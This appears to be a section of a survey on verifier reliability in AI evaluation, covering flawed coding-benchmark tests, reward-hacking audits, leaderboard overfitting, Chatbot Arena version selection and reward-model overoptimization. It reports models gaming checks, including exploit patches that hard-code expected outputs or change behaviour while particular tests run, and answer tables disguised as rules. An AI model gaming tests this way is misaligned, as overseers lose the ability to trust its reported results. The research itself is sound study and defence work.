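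That study, summarized by Wu and colleagues, examined 877 passing patches from three systems. Running all the developers' tests exposed 68 wrong patches. The researchers also generated tests to find inputs on which a patch and the developers' fix behave differently. These tests flagged 260 patches, of which 215 had passed all the developers' tests.

But a patch can differ from the developers' fix without being wrong. When the researchers inspected 77 of the flagged patches by hand, they judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51. Problem descriptions often do not specify what a program should do on unusual inputs, so the share of false acceptances depends on how one fills in those gaps.

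Tests also reject correct patches. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. Because of how these tasks were selected, the result is weak evidence about the other 362. But tests written alongside one fix often require details of that fix, such as the wording of an error message.

Adding tests can make this worse. For a fixed set of candidates, an added test can never enlarge the set that passes, so f and τ fall or stay the same. *SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthened the tests of SWE-bench Verified using deliberately broken patches. Wu and colleagues report that its first version required incidental details of the developers' fix on 53 of the 500 tasks, and its designers revised these tests. The final version rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had previously passed. The score of one agent, based on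 Google's Gemini 3 Pro, fell from 74.2% to 56.8%. Some of that drop may still come from rejecting valid alternatives.

### Attacking the tests on purpose

These audits looked at patches by systems that were trying to solve the task. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, deliberately searched for wrong patches that pass the tests. Rajan gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 the problem, the tests a solution had to pass and the first 30 lines of the developers' fix, and had it try to write patches that passed without solving the problem. A patch counted as an exploit only if it passed and behaved differently from the developers' fix when Rajan's software ran both.

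Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 11 of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks (22.4%). One patch returned the text "memoryview" because the test expected it. Another changed its behaviour when either of two particular test functions was running.

The first version of the audit reported 28.6%, a figure that other papers still repeat. On three of the original 14 tasks, the only "exploits" that passed were the developers' own fix, so Rajan removed them. Solving the problem may be the easiest way to pass the tests when the fix is only a line or two long.

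A stronger attacker, Claude Sonnet 5.5, found exploits on 57.8% of the same tasks on average over three runs, and on 32.0% when it did not see the fix. The rate when it saw the fix falls to 21.8% if only differences on inputs mentioned in the problem description count. These percentages are the share of tasks on which a particular attacker can reach a false acceptance, so they depend on the attacker as much as on the tests and are not values of f. The 49 tasks came from only two of SWE-bench's 12 projects.

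Models that are not trying to cheat produce wrong passes much less often. DeepSWE, a newer benchmark, allowed exploits on 9 of 112 tasks when Rajan attacked it with Claude Sonnet 5.5. Rajan also examined 1,344 passing patches from five leading models on its leaderboard and confirmed that 12 (0.9%) were wrong. This is a lower bound, because it counts a patch only if it fails a stated requirement and three reviews by language models agree. TestJack, a tool that writes extra tests and keeps those the reference solution passes, rejected 43.5% of passing attempts on the same benchmark. Its tests may reject some valid solutions that differ from the reference, as the first version of *SWE-ABS* did, and nobody has reconciled the two figures.

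Some wrong solutions that passed their tests have been used as training data. SWE-agent-LM-32B, a programming model, was trained on recorded attempts that had passed their tests. Rajan checked 873 of these attempts and found that 169 behaved differently from the correct fix on an input that the problem mentions. A language model judged 60 of the 169 to be wrong, or 6.9% of all the attempts checked. One checked for the random numbers the test would use and returned answers from a stored table. In two other public training sets, the shares were 5.4% and 2.3%. No human labelled any of these cases. When two models reviewed the first set, both judged 6.4% of the attempts wrong, and at least one judged 10.5% wrong.

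### Repairing tests and scoring new ones

The obvious repair for a known exploit is to add a test that passes on the correct solution and fails on the exploit. Language models often write tests that do neither. Of 105 machine-written tests that Rajan could run on the correct solution, 65 rejected it, the 61.9% defect rate mentioned earlier. Typical causes were a wrong import path or a check for the opposite of what the function's documentation described.

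Rajan also asked a language model to judge whether each test blocked its exploit. Running the code could check 61 of the tests that the judge approved, and the judge was wrong on 30 of them. It reported seven of eight exploitable tasks as repaired, but running the code confirmed only one. The reliable method was to run each new test on both the correct solution and the exploit. Using this check, an automatic process produced working tests for 290 of the 324 wrong patches that Rajan eventually confirmed in the SWE-agent-LM data.

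Mutation testing extends this check from known exploits to errors nobody has submitted yet. *Terminal-Bench-Science*, a benchmark of scientific tasks, grades files of results instead of programs, so Rajan mutated the correct results by scaling them, shuffling them or deleting values, and ran 780 corrupted versions through the graders. Five of 40 graders accepted clearly wrong results. One checked only the number of rows and the smallest value in each table, and gave full marks when the required locations were missing. A red-team agent that spent up to an hour on each task passed none of the 61 it finished, including four whose faulty graders the mutations had exposed.

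Researchers also train language models to write tests, with the mutation score as the reward. *Ockhamareto* (2026) bases 80% of the reward on the share of mutants a suite detects and 20% on tests that pass on the correct program. It gives no reward for coverage, because a model could raise coverage with checks such as "the result is not empty", which run the code without testing what it computes. *MIST-RL* (2026) also rewards a model for detecting mutants, and reports much shorter suites than an earlier test-writing model produced.

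Any score used as a reward becomes a verifier itself. *Ockhamareto* draws its mutants from a pool built in advance. A test writer that learns which small changes the tool tends to make could get a full score with tests that check for only those changes. The results above do not show whether this happens, because finding out would require measuring the tests on faults of a different kind.

Real wrong patches are a harder standard than mutants. SWEPatchTest, a collection by Wu and colleagues, contains 619 tasks and 82,579 AI-written patches. The best test writer produced a suite that fails on the faulty code and passes on the developers' fix for 59.29% of the tasks. Its suite also accepted every sampled correct patch and rejected every sampled wrong one for only 9.21%. This second requirement gets stricter as more patches are sampled. The patches are labeled using the original benchmarks' tests,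 so some of those labeled correct may be wrong.

### Listing the answers instead of finding the rule

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) found that some language models submit the equivalent of a stored table of answers when they have to find a logical rule. Each task describes a set of trains and their cars, and labels each train as going east or west. The model has to write a rule that explains the directions, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The checker applies the rule to the trains in the task and accepts it if it gets every direction right.

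The exploit is to write "train 0 goes east, train 1 goes east" and so on. Some answers disguised the list as a rule, for example "a train goes east if it has car 0_1 or car 10_1", where each car belongs to only one train.

Helff and colleagues detected both versions by renaming every train and car and checking the same answer again. A real rule about red cars still works, but a list that mentions train 0 fails because no train has that name any more. An answer that passes the original check but fails after the renaming is a shortcut.

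| Model | Solved on the hardest tasks | Shortcuts among 250 hardest tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44% | 59 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 184 |
| GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o | 1% to 2% | 0 |

Shortcuts were most common where genuine rules were hardest to find, and they increased when GPT-5 mini spent more effort on reasoning. Helff and colleagues attribute the shortcuts to reinforcement learning with automatic checkers, because models without such training produced none. The comparison is suggestive at best, since the researchers had to guess how OpenAI trained its models. Two of the three open Olmo models that had this kind of training also produced none.

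Their training experiment is stronger evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model for about 500 updates, one rewarded by the original checker and one by the check on renamed trains. With the original checker, the reward and the score on renamed trains rose together for about 250 updates, then separated until the gap reached about 3.5 points on a 10-point scale. With the other check, the gap stayed near zero. The experiment used one kind of puzzle and one small model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

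The original checker correctly tested whether an answer assigns the right direction to each train in the task. The designers also wanted the rule to work for new trains, which the checker did not test, so there was a specification gap. Renaming closed the part of the gap that the models had been using. It would not stop an answer that lists a full description of every eastbound train, such as "a short red car followed by a long blue one", because renaming does not change the descriptions. Only testing on trains outside the task would expose such an answer.

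### Should coding benchmarks require proofs?

Every repair so far adds more checks of the same kind. Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues argue in *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests* that such checks can never guarantee that most programs are correct, because they have more possible inputs than any suite can test. For example, Java's standard binary search added two list positions before halving the sum, and for very long lists the sum was too large for its number format. The error survived for nearly a decade because the tests never used lists that long. A proof covers every input, so the paper proposes that benchmarks require a proof that each program meets a formal specification.

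The recommendation relies on the fact that finite test suites leave inputs unchecked. It also assumes that the missed errors matter in practice and that a formal specification captures what people want better than tests do.

Amrollahi and colleagues' own experiment provides little evidence about the first assumption. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 wrote Lean programs for 342 small tasks. If a program passed its tests, the same model had up to 50 attempts to prove it correct and then up to 50 to prove it wrong. Neither model proved any passing program wrong. On the 189 tasks in the Verina collection, 142 of Claude's programs passed. Claude proved 29 of them correct and left 113 undecided. Amrollahi and colleagues accept that most of the undecided programs are probably correct. If so, requiring a proof would have rejected about four out of five correct programs, for a τ of about 0.2.

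They reply that users still have no machine-checked reason to trust code without a proof, and that harder software would widen the gap, though they expect stronger provers to narrow it. A low τ is a serious defect in a measure of programming skill, because the score then mostly reflects skill at writing proofs. It matters less to a buyer of software for a medical device, who can wait for a program that comes with a proof.

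The second assumption depends on how good the specifications are and how much work they take to write. Amrollahi and colleagues wrote specifications for six SWE-bench bugs that the projects' own tests had missed, with a median length of 28 lines. They present this as evidence that the work is manageable, since one specification can be used to check every model evaluated on the benchmark. But they selected the six from about twenty attempts, and each specification describes only the property that the bug violated.

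Full specifications take more work. Tan (2026) notes in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* that expert mathematicians on one well-known project needed a month to translate a single theorem's statement into Lean. Proofs about software often take three to ten lines for each line of code.

Program specifications can also be wrong, like the misstated theorems described earlier. Tan trained language models to write programs in Dafny, a language whose verifier checks each program against its specification. The share of programs that passed rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but Tan found that models were exploiting weak specifications instead of writing the intended programs. Tan then removed the vulnerable tasks and ran a new training run in which the model could respond to the verifier's messages, and the pass rate rose from 9.7% to 31.1%.

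Amrollahi and colleagues anticipate this objection. They argue that cheating a proof checker requires either a kernel bug, which they consider rare, or a specification that doesn't capture what was intended. They add that reviewers can read a specification because it is a single explicit statement. However, the Collatz disproof used a kernel bug, and Rajan found a Lean task in another benchmark that accepted a proof after a custom tactic had turned off the kernel's check.

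Reading the specification helps only if reviewers notice what it leaves out. One of the six bugs was in SymPy, a Python mathematics library. The faulty function was meant to list the derangements of a sequence, which are the rearrangements that leave no element in its original place. It compared each rearrangement with the sorted sequence instead of the original, so it accepted (1, 0) as a derangement of itself. The specification requires every accepted rearrangement to be a derangement, so the faulty code fails it. But a program that accepts nothing also meets the specification, as Amrollahi and colleagues point out. A single unit test that expects (0, 1) as a derangement of (1, 0) would catch that program.

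## Benchmarks and holdout sets that are reused

A benchmark scores each model, usually by the share of questions the model answers correctly. The questions are a sample from a larger population, such as all photographs of everyday objects, and the score estimates the model's accuracy on that population. Even if every answer key and test suite is correct, the estimate has a sampling error. The error is small and easy to calculate for a fresh holdout set, which contains only examples that nobody used to build the models. It can grow much larger once developers use the scores to decide what to build next.

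### The error of a fresh holdout set

Suppose a holdout set has n randomly drawn questions. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, the chance that a model's score differs from its true accuracy by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2ε²n). If k models take the test, the chance that at least one score is off by more than ε is at most k times as large. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, state this bound for models that do not depend on the holdout set. Setting it to 5% and solving for ε gives

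ε = √(ln(40k) / 2n).

With 10,000 questions, a single model's score is within 1.4 percentage points of its true accuracy 95% of the time. With 1,000 models, there is a 95% chance that all the scores are within 2.3 points at once, and with a million models, within 3.0. The error grows slowly because it depends on the square root of the logarithm of the number of models.

The factor k accounts for the luck of the best candidate. Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, recalls a cartoon that illustrates this luck with jelly beans. Anyone who tests enough colours for a link with acne will find one that passes a significance test by chance.

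A fresh benchmark is therefore a verifier with a known false acceptance rate f. Suppose a company wants models with a true accuracy above 80% and accepts any that score at least 82.3%. If it tests 1,000 models whose true accuracy is 80% or lower, the chance that it accepts any of them is at most 5%.

### Why the bound fails when scores guide the next model

The bound applies only if developers choose all the models before seeing any scores. Developers usually look at a score, change the model and test again, so the later models depend on the holdout questions. Researchers call the resulting inflation of scores adaptive overfitting.

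The bound has to cover every model that could have been submitted, and adaptivity makes the number of possible models enormous. Suppose a developer makes 1,000 submissions, learns only whether each one passed, and uses the results to build a final model. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences of results, and each could lead to a different final model. Using 2¹⁰⁰⁰ for k in the formula gives an error of 19 points instead of 2.3. Exact scores give the developer more information than pass or fail, so the guarantee is even weaker.

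### Winning with random answers

Blum and Hardt describe an attack that exploits this dependence without any knowledge of the subject. The attacker submits random answers to a set of yes/no questions, keeps the submissions that score above half, and answers each question with the majority vote of those it kept.

On a benchmark of 100 two-choice questions, a random submission gets 50 right on average, but submissions that score above 50 average 54.3. By symmetry, each of these is right on any particular question with probability q = 0.543. A majority vote of three such submissions is right with probability 3q² − 2q³, or 56.5%. An attacker needs about seven random submissions to find three that score above 50, so seven submissions are enough to raise the expected benchmark score by 6.5 points. Accuracy on new questions remains 50%.

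The gain grows in proportion to √(k/n). The table gives the expected results for 10,000 questions.

| Random submissions | Error bound for models fixed in advance | Benchmark score of the majority vote | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0 points | 52% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 2.3 points | 57% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 2.5 points | 71% | 50% |

An attacker who also flips the answers of submissions that scored below half can use every submission, and reaches 60% with 1,000 of them. If the benchmark accepts anything above 55% as better than guessing, f is almost zero for a single random submission and close to 1 for this attacker. The attack still works when the published scores are rounded, as long as the rounding error stays below about 1/√n, which is one percentage point here.

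The optimizer can also be a whole research community. Many groups try ideas, publish the ones that raise the benchmark score, and combine published ideas in their next models. This resembles the attack even if nobody intends it and no group makes many submissions.

An ordinary-looking analysis can produce the same result. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples, 10,000 holdout examples and 10,000 random variables unrelated to the labels. The analyst kept only variables whose correlation with the label was large enough and had the same sign in both sets. A classifier built from 500 of these variables scored over 63% on the holdout set, although no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. The score was inflated because the analyst had already used the holdout set to select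 variables, a step that looks like a precaution.

### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues proposed a remedy called Thresholdout, in which a program controls access to the holdout set. The analyst can use the training set freely. For each model the analyst submits, the program does the following:

1. It computes the model's accuracy on the training set and on the holdout set.
2. It compares the difference with a threshold, such as 4 points, after adding a little random noise.
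3. If the difference is below the threshold, it returns the training accuracy, which the analyst already knew.
4. If the difference is above the threshold, it returns the holdout accuracy plus some noise and deducts one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

For example, if a model scores 80% on the training set and 79% on the holdout set, the analyst gets the answer 80% and learns only that the two scores roughly agree. If it scores 90% and 79%, the analyst gets an answer near 79% and learns that the model has overfitted the training set.

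Because of the noise, replacing any one holdout example would barely change the probabilities of the answers. This property, called differential privacy, comes from research on protecting the privacy of people in databases. It helps here because an analyst who cannot detect the influence of single examples cannot tailor a model to them.

Dwork and colleagues prove that the number of submissions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as few of them overfit. The constants in the proof are far from practical, since 1,000 submissions, a budget of ten and an accuracy of 5 points would require about 70 million holdout examples. Their experiment used much lower settings than the proof requires, and the method still prevented the false 63%. When they made 20 of the variables informative, the analyst still found a good classifier.

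### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed their remedy for competitions, where participants mainly need to know the best score so far. The Ladder works as follows:

1. The organizer chooses a margin, such as one point, and stores the best score released so far.
2. When a new submission arrives, the program computes its score on the holdout set.
3. If the score beats the stored best by more than the margin, the program releases it, rounded to the nearest multiple of the margin, and stores it as the new best.
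4. Otherwise, the program repeats the old best score.

With a margin of one point, the released score can rise at most about a hundred times, no matter how many submissions there are. The released scores therefore carry little information about the holdout set. The worst-case error grows with the cube root of (log k)/n, whereas the majority-vote attack on ordinary scores produces error that grows with the square root of k/n.

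The Ladder stops the attack because the attacker learns nothing useful from most random submissions. The i-th random submission has a 1/i chance of being the best so far, so only about seven or eight of 1,000 submissions set a record, even if no minimum improvement is required. The attacker can combine only those, instead of 500. In a simulation with 4,000 labels, Blum and Hardt found that the final score exceeded the true score by no more than expected from the luckiest random submission.

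The proven guarantee is much weaker than this result. For 1,000 submissions and 10,000 questions, the formula allows an error of about 16 points even with the best choice of margin. The Ladder also loses some completeness, because a model that is better by less than the margin gets no credit. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a weakness in the Ladder that leads to severe overfitting when the holdout set is small. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of examples needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant controls.

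Blum and Hardt also reran a real competition from Kaggle, a machine learning contest platform, using a version of the Ladder that sets its own margin. Across 1,785 submissions, the ranking hardly changed. Little overfitting had occurred in that competition, so the test shows that the Ladder does little harm to honest participants, but not that they needed it.

### New test images and 120 competitions

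By the late 2010s, researchers had reused a few image benchmarks for years, which made them a good test of the theory. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for two of them, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, by following the original procedures as closely as they could. Existing classifiers were less accurate on the new images, with drops of 3 to 15% on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14% on ImageNet.

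These drops are more likely to have come from the new images being slightly harder than from years of adaptive overfitting. Overfitting should have made the newest models lose the most, since their designers had the most earlier results to learn from. But each point of improvement on the old test set corresponded to more than a point on the new one, so the better models lost less. The old benchmark was therefore a good guide to which models were better, even though it overstated their accuracy on slightly different images.

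Kaggle competitions avoid the problem of harder images. Participants submit predictions for a whole test set, and a public leaderboard shows their scores on one part of it. The other part, usually a random split, determines the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared the two scores across 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions.

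In most of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, average public and private scores were within 2 points of each other. Five competitions had larger gaps, but one used a non-random split and the others had very small test sets or data from only seven people. Even among the top 10% of submissions, which had probably adapted most to the public scores, the difference was typically below one point. Roelofs and colleagues suggest a minimum of 10,000 test examples.

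In most of the largest competitions, gaps between public and private scores were larger than chance alone would produce, especially among the top submissions, so overfitting cannot be ruled out. Individual teams also overfitted. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a contest on detecting the Higgs boson in which one team adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score. The team led the public leaderboard but finished eighth.

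Kaggle is also a favourable case for reuse. The platform limits how often participants can submit, and they have little reason to attack the public score because they know it will not decide the prize. The results show that reuse does little harm under these conditions. They are weaker evidence about leaderboards where participants compete for the public score itself.

### Why reuse did less harm than feared

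Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers behave as if they were using the Ladder. If researchers react only to results that clearly beat the previous best, they learn little about the test set from other results.

Another explanation is that models resemble one another. If two models are equally accurate and exactly one of them is right on a share d of the n questions, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of √(d/n). With 10,000 yes/no questions, this is 0.7 percentage points for two random guessers, which differ on half the questions, and 0.4 points for two models that differ on 15%, so chance produces smaller gaps between similar models. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, found that image classifiers are highly similar and that this prolongs the useful life of a test set. Random submissions also reveal much less on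 ImageNet than on yes/no questions, because a random guess among its 1,000 categories is almost never right.

A third line of research concerns how much information a successful model takes from the test set. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, studied AI agents that repeatedly improved a model using scores on a validation set, which serves as the reused holdout. For each new best model, one agent described the strategy in at most 32 tokens (pieces of words). A new agent then rebuilt the model from this description and the training data, without access to the validation set. The rebuilt model matched the original within 5% in 38 of 41 cases.

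A description that short can specify only a limited number of models, so the bound for models fixed in advance applies, with k equal to that number. Telling the agents only whether each model improved on the best so far, a one-bit version of the Ladder, also worked as well as giving them full scores on all eight tasks.

The same procedure can detect overfitting. Bertran and colleagues gave agents direct access to the validation examples and told them to maximize the validation score by any means. In 38 of 102 cases, the validation score was more than 10% better than the score on untouched data. New agents that worked from a 128-token description reproduced none of these 38 results and all but six of the other 64. The agents mostly cheated in crude ways, such as training on the validation examples, so the test may be less reliable for subtler overfitting.

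Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 models to compare choosing training settings by test score, which textbooks forbid, with choosing them by score on a separate validation set. On the two image benchmarks, both methods picked the same settings in over 40% of runs. The gain from using the test set was usually smaller than the ordinary variation between runs, and the ranking of models barely changed.

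This is good evidence about picking the best of a few candidates. But Fregonara and colleagues drew the 30 settings for each run at random in advance, which is close to the case the simple bound covers. A search that uses each score to design the next candidate could overfit more.

### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Companies have stronger reasons to optimize for public leaderboards of language models. On Chatbot Arena, which the organization LMArena runs, users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Leaving aside how good these votes are as judgments, a topic for the next section, the leaderboard turns them into scores with the Bradley-Terry model. If model A has score a and model B has score b, A wins with probability

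1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400)).

A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time.

New votes arrive constantly, so a developer cannot learn the answers to a fixed test. But a developer can enter several versions of a model and publish only the one that scores best. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some companies did this. They identified 27 private versions that Meta tested between January and March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 that Google tested in the same period. They found none from academic laboratories.

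Selecting the best of several noisy scores raises the published score even if all the versions are identical. After v votes against equally strong opponents, a score has a standard deviation of roughly 350/√v points, or 11 points after 1,000 votes. With that many votes each, the best of 27 identical versions would on average score two standard deviations, or 22 points, above their true score. With 3,000 votes each, the expected gain falls to 13 points.

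Singh and colleagues tested this on the real leaderboard by entering the same model twice under different names. It scored 1,052 under one name and 1,069 under the other, and four other models ranked between the two entries. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes the size of the effect. It estimates a gain of about 11 points from 50 versions with 3,000 votes each, close to the 14 from the rough formula. It also correctly points out that the confidence intervals of the two scores for the identical model overlap, but a leaderboard that ranks models by score still turns such chance differences into different ranks.

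LMArena's objection to the simulations of Singh and colleagues is stronger. Their paper reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena replies that these figures depend on an arbitrarily chosen spread between the versions. If the versions differ in quality, part of the gain comes legitimately from picking a better model.

The two sides also disagree about fairness. Singh and colleagues say an unstated policy gave a few companies more opportunities. LMArena answers that it published its policy in March 2024 and that any developer may enter several versions if there is capacity. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since several of the researchers work for Cohere, which enters its own models, and LMArena is defending its product.

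Collecting new votes is a simple way to separate luck from quality. If a version is selected on the basis of 3,000 votes and then receives another 3,000, the bias from luck in its combined score halves, while any real advantage remains. A score based only on the new votes would have no such bias. LMArena said that if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived. Singh and colleagues want developers to publish the scores of all versions and to test at most about three at a time.

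Llama 4's leaderboard score had another problem besides selection. Willison (2025) quotes the leaderboard's operators as saying that Meta's entry was a version customized to appeal to human voters, and that Meta should have made this clearer. They also added the publicly released version to the leaderboard. More votes would not have corrected the error, because the score was for a different model from the one people could download. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) argues that even impartially run leaderboards can be manipulated if they rely on the Bradley-Terry model.

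### Benchmarks with many scores

Many language-model benchmarks report a separate score for each task, and users weight the tasks differently. This weakens the Ladder's protection because a model that sets no overall record may still set one under a particular weighting, so more submissions reveal information about the test set.

Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, prove how much this matters in the worst case. If the number of criteria is fixed, the number of test questions needed grows with log k, as it does for models fixed in advance. If the number of criteria grows in proportion to log k, the number of questions needed grows with √k. For a million submissions, log k is about 14 and √k is 1,000, although the constants in these formulas also matter.

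They also adapted the majority-vote attack to four real benchmarks. They chose two existing language models with different strengths and created thousands of routers, programs that send each question to one model or the other by a random rule. They submitted the routers and combined the promising ones by majority vote. With restricted feedback, the attacker saw an overall score only when it set a new record. With richer feedback, the attacker saw a router's task scores unless an earlier submission had matched or beaten it on every task.

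The table shows how often the final router ranked first on the reused questions but not on questions that Allouah and Duchi had set aside.

| Benchmark | Only overall records visible | Task scores visible |
|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 56.0% | 93.2% |
| LiveBench | 76.0% | 88.4% |
| HELM Lite | 0.8% | 99.2% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 61.2% | 100% |

The final router never ranked first on the held-out questions. Requiring a larger improvement before releasing any scores reduced the number of false winners, but a large threshold also hid real progress. The attack used 32,768 submissions on three of the benchmarks and 2,048 on LiveBench, far more than most developers would make. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development causes the same problem, but their results give reason to doubt that the reassuring history of single-score benchmarks applies to these leaderboards.

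### Contamination is a different problem

A model's score can also be too high because its training data contained the test questions. This is called contamination, and it requires no feedback from the leaderboard. A model that can answer half of a benchmark's questions and has memorized the answers to a fifth of the rest will score 60% on its first submission. The Ladder would release this score as a genuine record, since it controls only what developers learn from scores.

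Adaptive reuse, by contrast, can occur even if nobody outside the organizing team has seen the questions, so keeping a test secret helps against contamination but does not stop the majority-vote attack. The ImageNet and Kaggle evidence is about reuse, so it offers little reassurance about language models trained on large amounts of web text that may include the benchmarks.

Bertran and colleagues faced this problem because their agents' underlying language model might have memorized parts of the validation data. They argue that memorization is unlikely to explain their results, since the agents improved over many attempts instead of starting with their best model. They also banned models already trained on tasks such as ImageNet. Still, they recommend repeating the work with data collected after the language model's training ended.

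Training on questions that merely resemble the test is harder to classify. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Chatbot Arena data. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of questions from the leaderboard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. It improved little on other tasks. LMArena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses a language model as the judge, so the result may not carry over to human votes. If it does, such training makes a model better at pleasing the leaderboard's users, but the higher score is misleading as a measure of general ability.

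## Reward models and language-model judges

Chatbot Arena turns people's votes into one score for each model. A reward model is a neural network that developers train on similar votes to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. It gives each answer a score, so it can also grade answers that nobody has voted on. A language-model judge grades answers by following instructions in ordinary language, often with no special training. Developers use both for tasks such as writing or medical advice, where no rule or test can distinguish a good answer from a bad one.

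### How a reward model learns from comparisons

Training starts from a collection of questions, each with two answers and a record of which one a person preferred. The reward model reads a question and an answer and outputs a number r. The Bradley-Terry formula, on a different scale from Chatbot Arena's, then gives the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A)).

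The predicted probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.2, the model predicts a 73% chance that the person will choose A. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B. Training adjusts the network to reduce the total penalty, so an unexpected vote for B raises B's score and lowers A's.

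### How a prompted judge grades

A prompted judge receives the question, the answer and instructions. It may give a score from 0 to 9, mark the answer as correct or incorrect, or choose the better of two answers. The task is easiest if the judge also has a reference answer, because it only has to decide whether, for instance, "180 minutes" means the same as "3 hours". Without a reference answer, it has to solve the problem itself or check the answer for mistakes.

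A rubric is a list of criteria for one question, often with weights. The judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share it marks as met. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for exactly three bullet points that mention Paris and avoid the word "travel". An answer that meets two of the three requirements earns 2/3.

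### What counts as an error

Anyone can show that a test suite wrongly accepted a sorting program by finding a list the program fails to sort. But if a reward model gives a high score to a dull essay, the only evidence against the score is someone else's opinion. A learned judge's specification is a set of past votes or the wording of some instructions, from which a network has generalized in ways nobody wrote down. The false acceptance rate f and the true acceptance rate τ are therefore defined only relative to a chosen reference, such as the majority vote of many people or the verdict of a stronger model.

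The human judgments used to train a reward model can also be wrong. In a 2017 experiment, a robotic hand trained on human feedback learned only to appear to grasp a ball. A reward model that perfectly predicted the evaluators' votes would have scored this behavior as a success.

### True reward rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when an optimizer keeps raising a reward model's score. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. Its scores, the "gold" reward, determined the preferred answer in each of 100,000 pairs. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these preferences. They then optimized a language model against each smaller reward model and tracked the gold reward.

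They measured the amount of optimization by the Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL), which is zero if the language model gives every answer the same probability as at the start and grows as the probabilities change. With d = √KL, the gold reward followed

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling and

R = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β are constants that depend on the reward model and the method. Suppose that α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n sampling. The gold reward then peaks at d = 2, which corresponds to choosing the best-scoring of about 150 answers. At d = 4, or about 24 million answers, the chosen answer is no better than a random one. With reinforcement learning, the gold reward returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. The small reward model's own score keeps rising throughout.

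Gao and colleagues chose the first formula after seeing samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

The gold reward falls because optimization produces answers unlike those in the training comparisons. If longer answers were usually better in those comparisons, for example, a reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping. Noise alone cannot explain the fall. If a reward model's score were the true quality plus random noise with the same spread as the quality, an answer that scored 4 points above average would be only 2 points better than average in expectation, but higher-scoring answers would still tend to be better.

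Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the damage came more slowly. Training on more comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than guessing. A penalty for moving away from the starting model had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping early.

The gold reward came from another reward model, which may make some of the same errors as the small ones. The experiment also didn't account for differences between what people vote for and what they want. Gao and colleagues warned that the formulas might fail once language models could actively manipulate a reward model.

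### Later work on over-optimization

Some training methods skip the reward model and adjust the language model directly from the comparisons, but they can overoptimize too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) replaced the gold reward with the share of comparisons won, as judged by GPT-4. The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these results, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline in the share won and may have made it worse.

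*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) models the quality of each answer as an independent draw from a normal distribution. M comparisons provide information about at most 2M answers, and the best of them lies at most about √(2 ln 2M) standard deviations above the average. This limit is 3.8 standard deviations for 600 comparisons and 5.2 for 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises it by only 37%. The theory also implies that the distance a model may safely move, measured as KL, should grow with the logarithm of M.

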